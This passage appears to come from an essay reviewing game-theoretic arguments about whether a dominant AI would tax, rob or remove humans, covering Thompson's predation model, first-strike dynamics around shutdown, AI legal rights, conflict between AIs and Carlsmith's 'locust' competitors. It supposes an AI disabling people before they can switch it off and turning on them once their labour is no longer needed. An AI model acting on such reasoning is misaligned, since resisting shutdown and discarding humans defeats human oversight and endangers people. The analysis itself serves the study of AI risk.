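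Next he makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it rivals of equal strength. People can now take some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. Let *S* be what the AI gets by stealing everything in one round, *T* what it gets each round by taking a smaller share, and *s* what it gets each round after people have fled. Taking the smaller share pays if

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ),

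which simplifies to δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*). If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI restrains itself when δ is at least 0.5. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft". It works only if the rival takes less, and it fails if the AIs collude.

Thompson then considers a single dominant AI with no rivals. The same inequality applies, but *s* is now low because people who have lost everything stop producing much. The AI therefore taxes them instead of taking everything, like Olson's stationary bandit. Thompson expects it to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and thinks it might even limit its own power to tax so that people produce more. He argues that a patient slave owner would likewise feed and educate its slaves if that raised their output.

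In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. The AI will steal any surplus people produce, so they produce just enough to live on. The AI can then ignore them and get *I*, or pay in advance for zinc worth *E* to it that they will deliver later. It will pay in advance if β ≥ *I*/*E*, where β is the weight it gives to the later delivery. If *I* is 3 and *E* is 5, a β of 0.6 is enough. The AI has nothing to steal before it pays, and what people produce afterwards already belongs to it. Thompson took this idea from economist Peter Leeson's study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

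Thompson says that people fare progressively worse as he removes their protections. Yet in this last case, people get their highest payoff in the model if the AI pays, whereas the monopolist only takes from them. The model doesn't explain why people under the monopolist don't also refuse to produce a surplus, because it gives them no choices in that case.

Thompson concludes that complete predation requires three failures at once: people can't impose sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

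### When people cost more than they produce

That conclusion depends on an assumption about *s*. The AI in Thompson's model can tax people or rob them, but it can't replace them. Suppose it could remove them, take everything they have, and use their land and energy itself. Let *R* be what it would then earn each round. With *S* at 10 and *T* at 6 as before, it prefers taxing people under these conditions:

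| What the AI earns each round without people (*R*) | Patience (δ) needed for it to keep them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 5.9 | 0.98 |
| 6 or more | no value is enough |

Once *R* reaches *T*, patience no longer protects people and, as in the models of war, can make the AI more likely to remove them. If the effort of removing people reduces the AI's payoff to 2 in the first round, but it gets 7 in every later round, an AI with δ below 0.8 keeps taxing them, while a more patient one removes them.

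Thompson defends his assumption by appealing to *comparative advantage*. Suppose an hour of the AI's time could produce either 10 baskets of fish or a design worth $100. Every basket it catches then costs it $10 in lost design work. If the rowers catch one basket an hour and can't design anything, the AI is better off letting them fish, even though it fishes ten times as fast.

This shows how a given AI and a given crew of rowers should divide the work, but not that the rowers are worth keeping. If the ground and fuel that support them could instead support another machine that lands ten baskets an hour, the AI gives up ten baskets to get one by keeping the rowers. Carlsmith, a philosopher who discussed these questions in a 2025 talk, expects human labour to become "wildly uncompetitive" in the long run. If he is right, *R* will eventually exceed *T*, and people could face the worst outcome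 even from a patient AI.

Refusing to work wouldn't help people either. The AI would lose the zinc they would have made, but it could still take the land they live on. Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests they could pay it to stop, but an AI that can take whatever it wants has little reason to accept payment.

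His model is more persuasive for the period before machines can replace most human work. People could still be productive then, and the AI would depend on the mines, power stations and factories they run. The danger is that the AI could wait until it no longer needs people and then turn against them.

### When strengths are close

Sanctions and exit work only if somebody is strong enough to resist the AI, so they depend on power being fairly even. That could be the case if people can still switch the AI off, or if there are several AIs of similar strength.

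In the first situation, both sides may have reason to strike. People may want to shut the AI down before it grows stronger, and the AI may want to disable them before they do. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful first strike is worth 3, suffering one is worth −5, and a war that both start is worth −2. These payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack.

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs legal rights to resolve this dilemma, chiefly the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI that can keep what it earns has something to lose by fighting. If trade brings each side another 0.5 for each round of peace, holding back is better than striking first once both sides expect more than four rounds.

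Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to strike too. For peace to hold, the AI also has to believe that people won't withdraw its rights later. If the AI's strength raises the value of its first strike from 3 to 10, the two sides have to expect more than 18 rounds of trade. An AI that could also seize the goods it used to buy would gain nothing from trading. Rights may therefore work best if people grant them early, but they don't remove the commitment problem that a rapid shift in power creates.

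If several AIs were similarly strong, some might protect people from the others. POWER's developer suggests that the argument from a stronger agent would then not depend on aliens, since an AI that attacks people may alarm its peers. But peers can tolerate each other and still exploit the weak, as the European powers did in the nineteenth century. To protect people, an AI would have to see an attack on them as a sign that it could be attacked too, and be willing to act on that threat.

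The AIs might also fight each other. Clifton and colleagues, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, ask why very capable agents would fight when a settlement would avoid the damage. AIs may be able to solve the problems that Fearon identified. They could let others inspect their code to prove how strong or determined they are, and rewrite themselves so that they can't break a promise. Conflict remains possible if they can't or won't do these things. An AI may keep part of its code secret because revealing it would expose a weakness, and some AIs may simply want to harm others. Two AIs could also each bind themselves to accept no less than 60% of a prize before learning what the other had done.

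A war between AIs could be as dangerous for people as a deliberate attack, even if the AIs had nothing against them. *Will artificial superintelligence kill us* bases its hopes on AIs seeing a practical benefit in preserving humanity, but warns that intense conflict between them could make the Earth uninhabitable.

If one AI is far ahead, that danger disappears, and so do sanctions and the option of leaving. The AI's remaining reasons to spare people are their usefulness, which may not last, and its uncertainty about whether there is a stronger power it has never met.

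### Whether restraint can survive competition

An AI that spares the weak may lose to one that doesn't. In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith distinguishes this worry from ordinary arms races. An enforceable agreement could end an ordinary arms race to both sides' benefit, but coordination can't help if one side likes the race.

His test is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, an agent with good values can copy whatever a ruthless rival does to gain resources and differ only in how it finally uses them. Good values would then be no handicap, and an AI that wants happy people would spread through the galaxy in the same way as one that wants paperclips.

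Carlsmith's main counterexample is a *locust*, an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even making paperclips, would not do this. Nobody can negotiate a slower pace with locusts, because they want to burn galaxies.

The effect of the extra speed depends on how growth works. If both sides expand outwards through empty space, being 1% faster gives the locusts about 3% more volume, and that advantage never grows. If resources multiply, the locusts double their holdings 101 times while the restrained side doubles its own 100 times, so they end up with twice as much. That ratio doubles again with every further 100 doublings by the restrained side.

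The outcome also depends on whether the locusts can take what others already hold. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that war in space favours the defender, but he is less sure. One commenter on the talk puts the chance that it does at perhaps 80%, and estimates that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. If defenders do have the advantage, restrained agents can keep their share without matching the locusts' speed.

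Sparing a planet takes so few of an AI's resources that this alone would hardly slow it down. Carlsmith lists other handicaps that could matter more. An agent may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause suffering. It may stop to reflect while its rival acts. If it cares about fragile humans, it also has to defend them, which gives an enemy an easy target.

The usual remedy is to prevent the competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create agents with locust-like values or by limiting how fast anyone may expand. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a lot of this, but it frightens him because whoever enforced such rules could become a tyrant or stop all further progress. He compares this kind of prevention to Cronus eating his children so they couldn't overthrow him.

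It would also mean abandoning conditional tolerance, because a locust might be too strong to stop by the time it attacked. In the bay, the other crews would have to sink a trawler whose owners had so far only built more trawlers.
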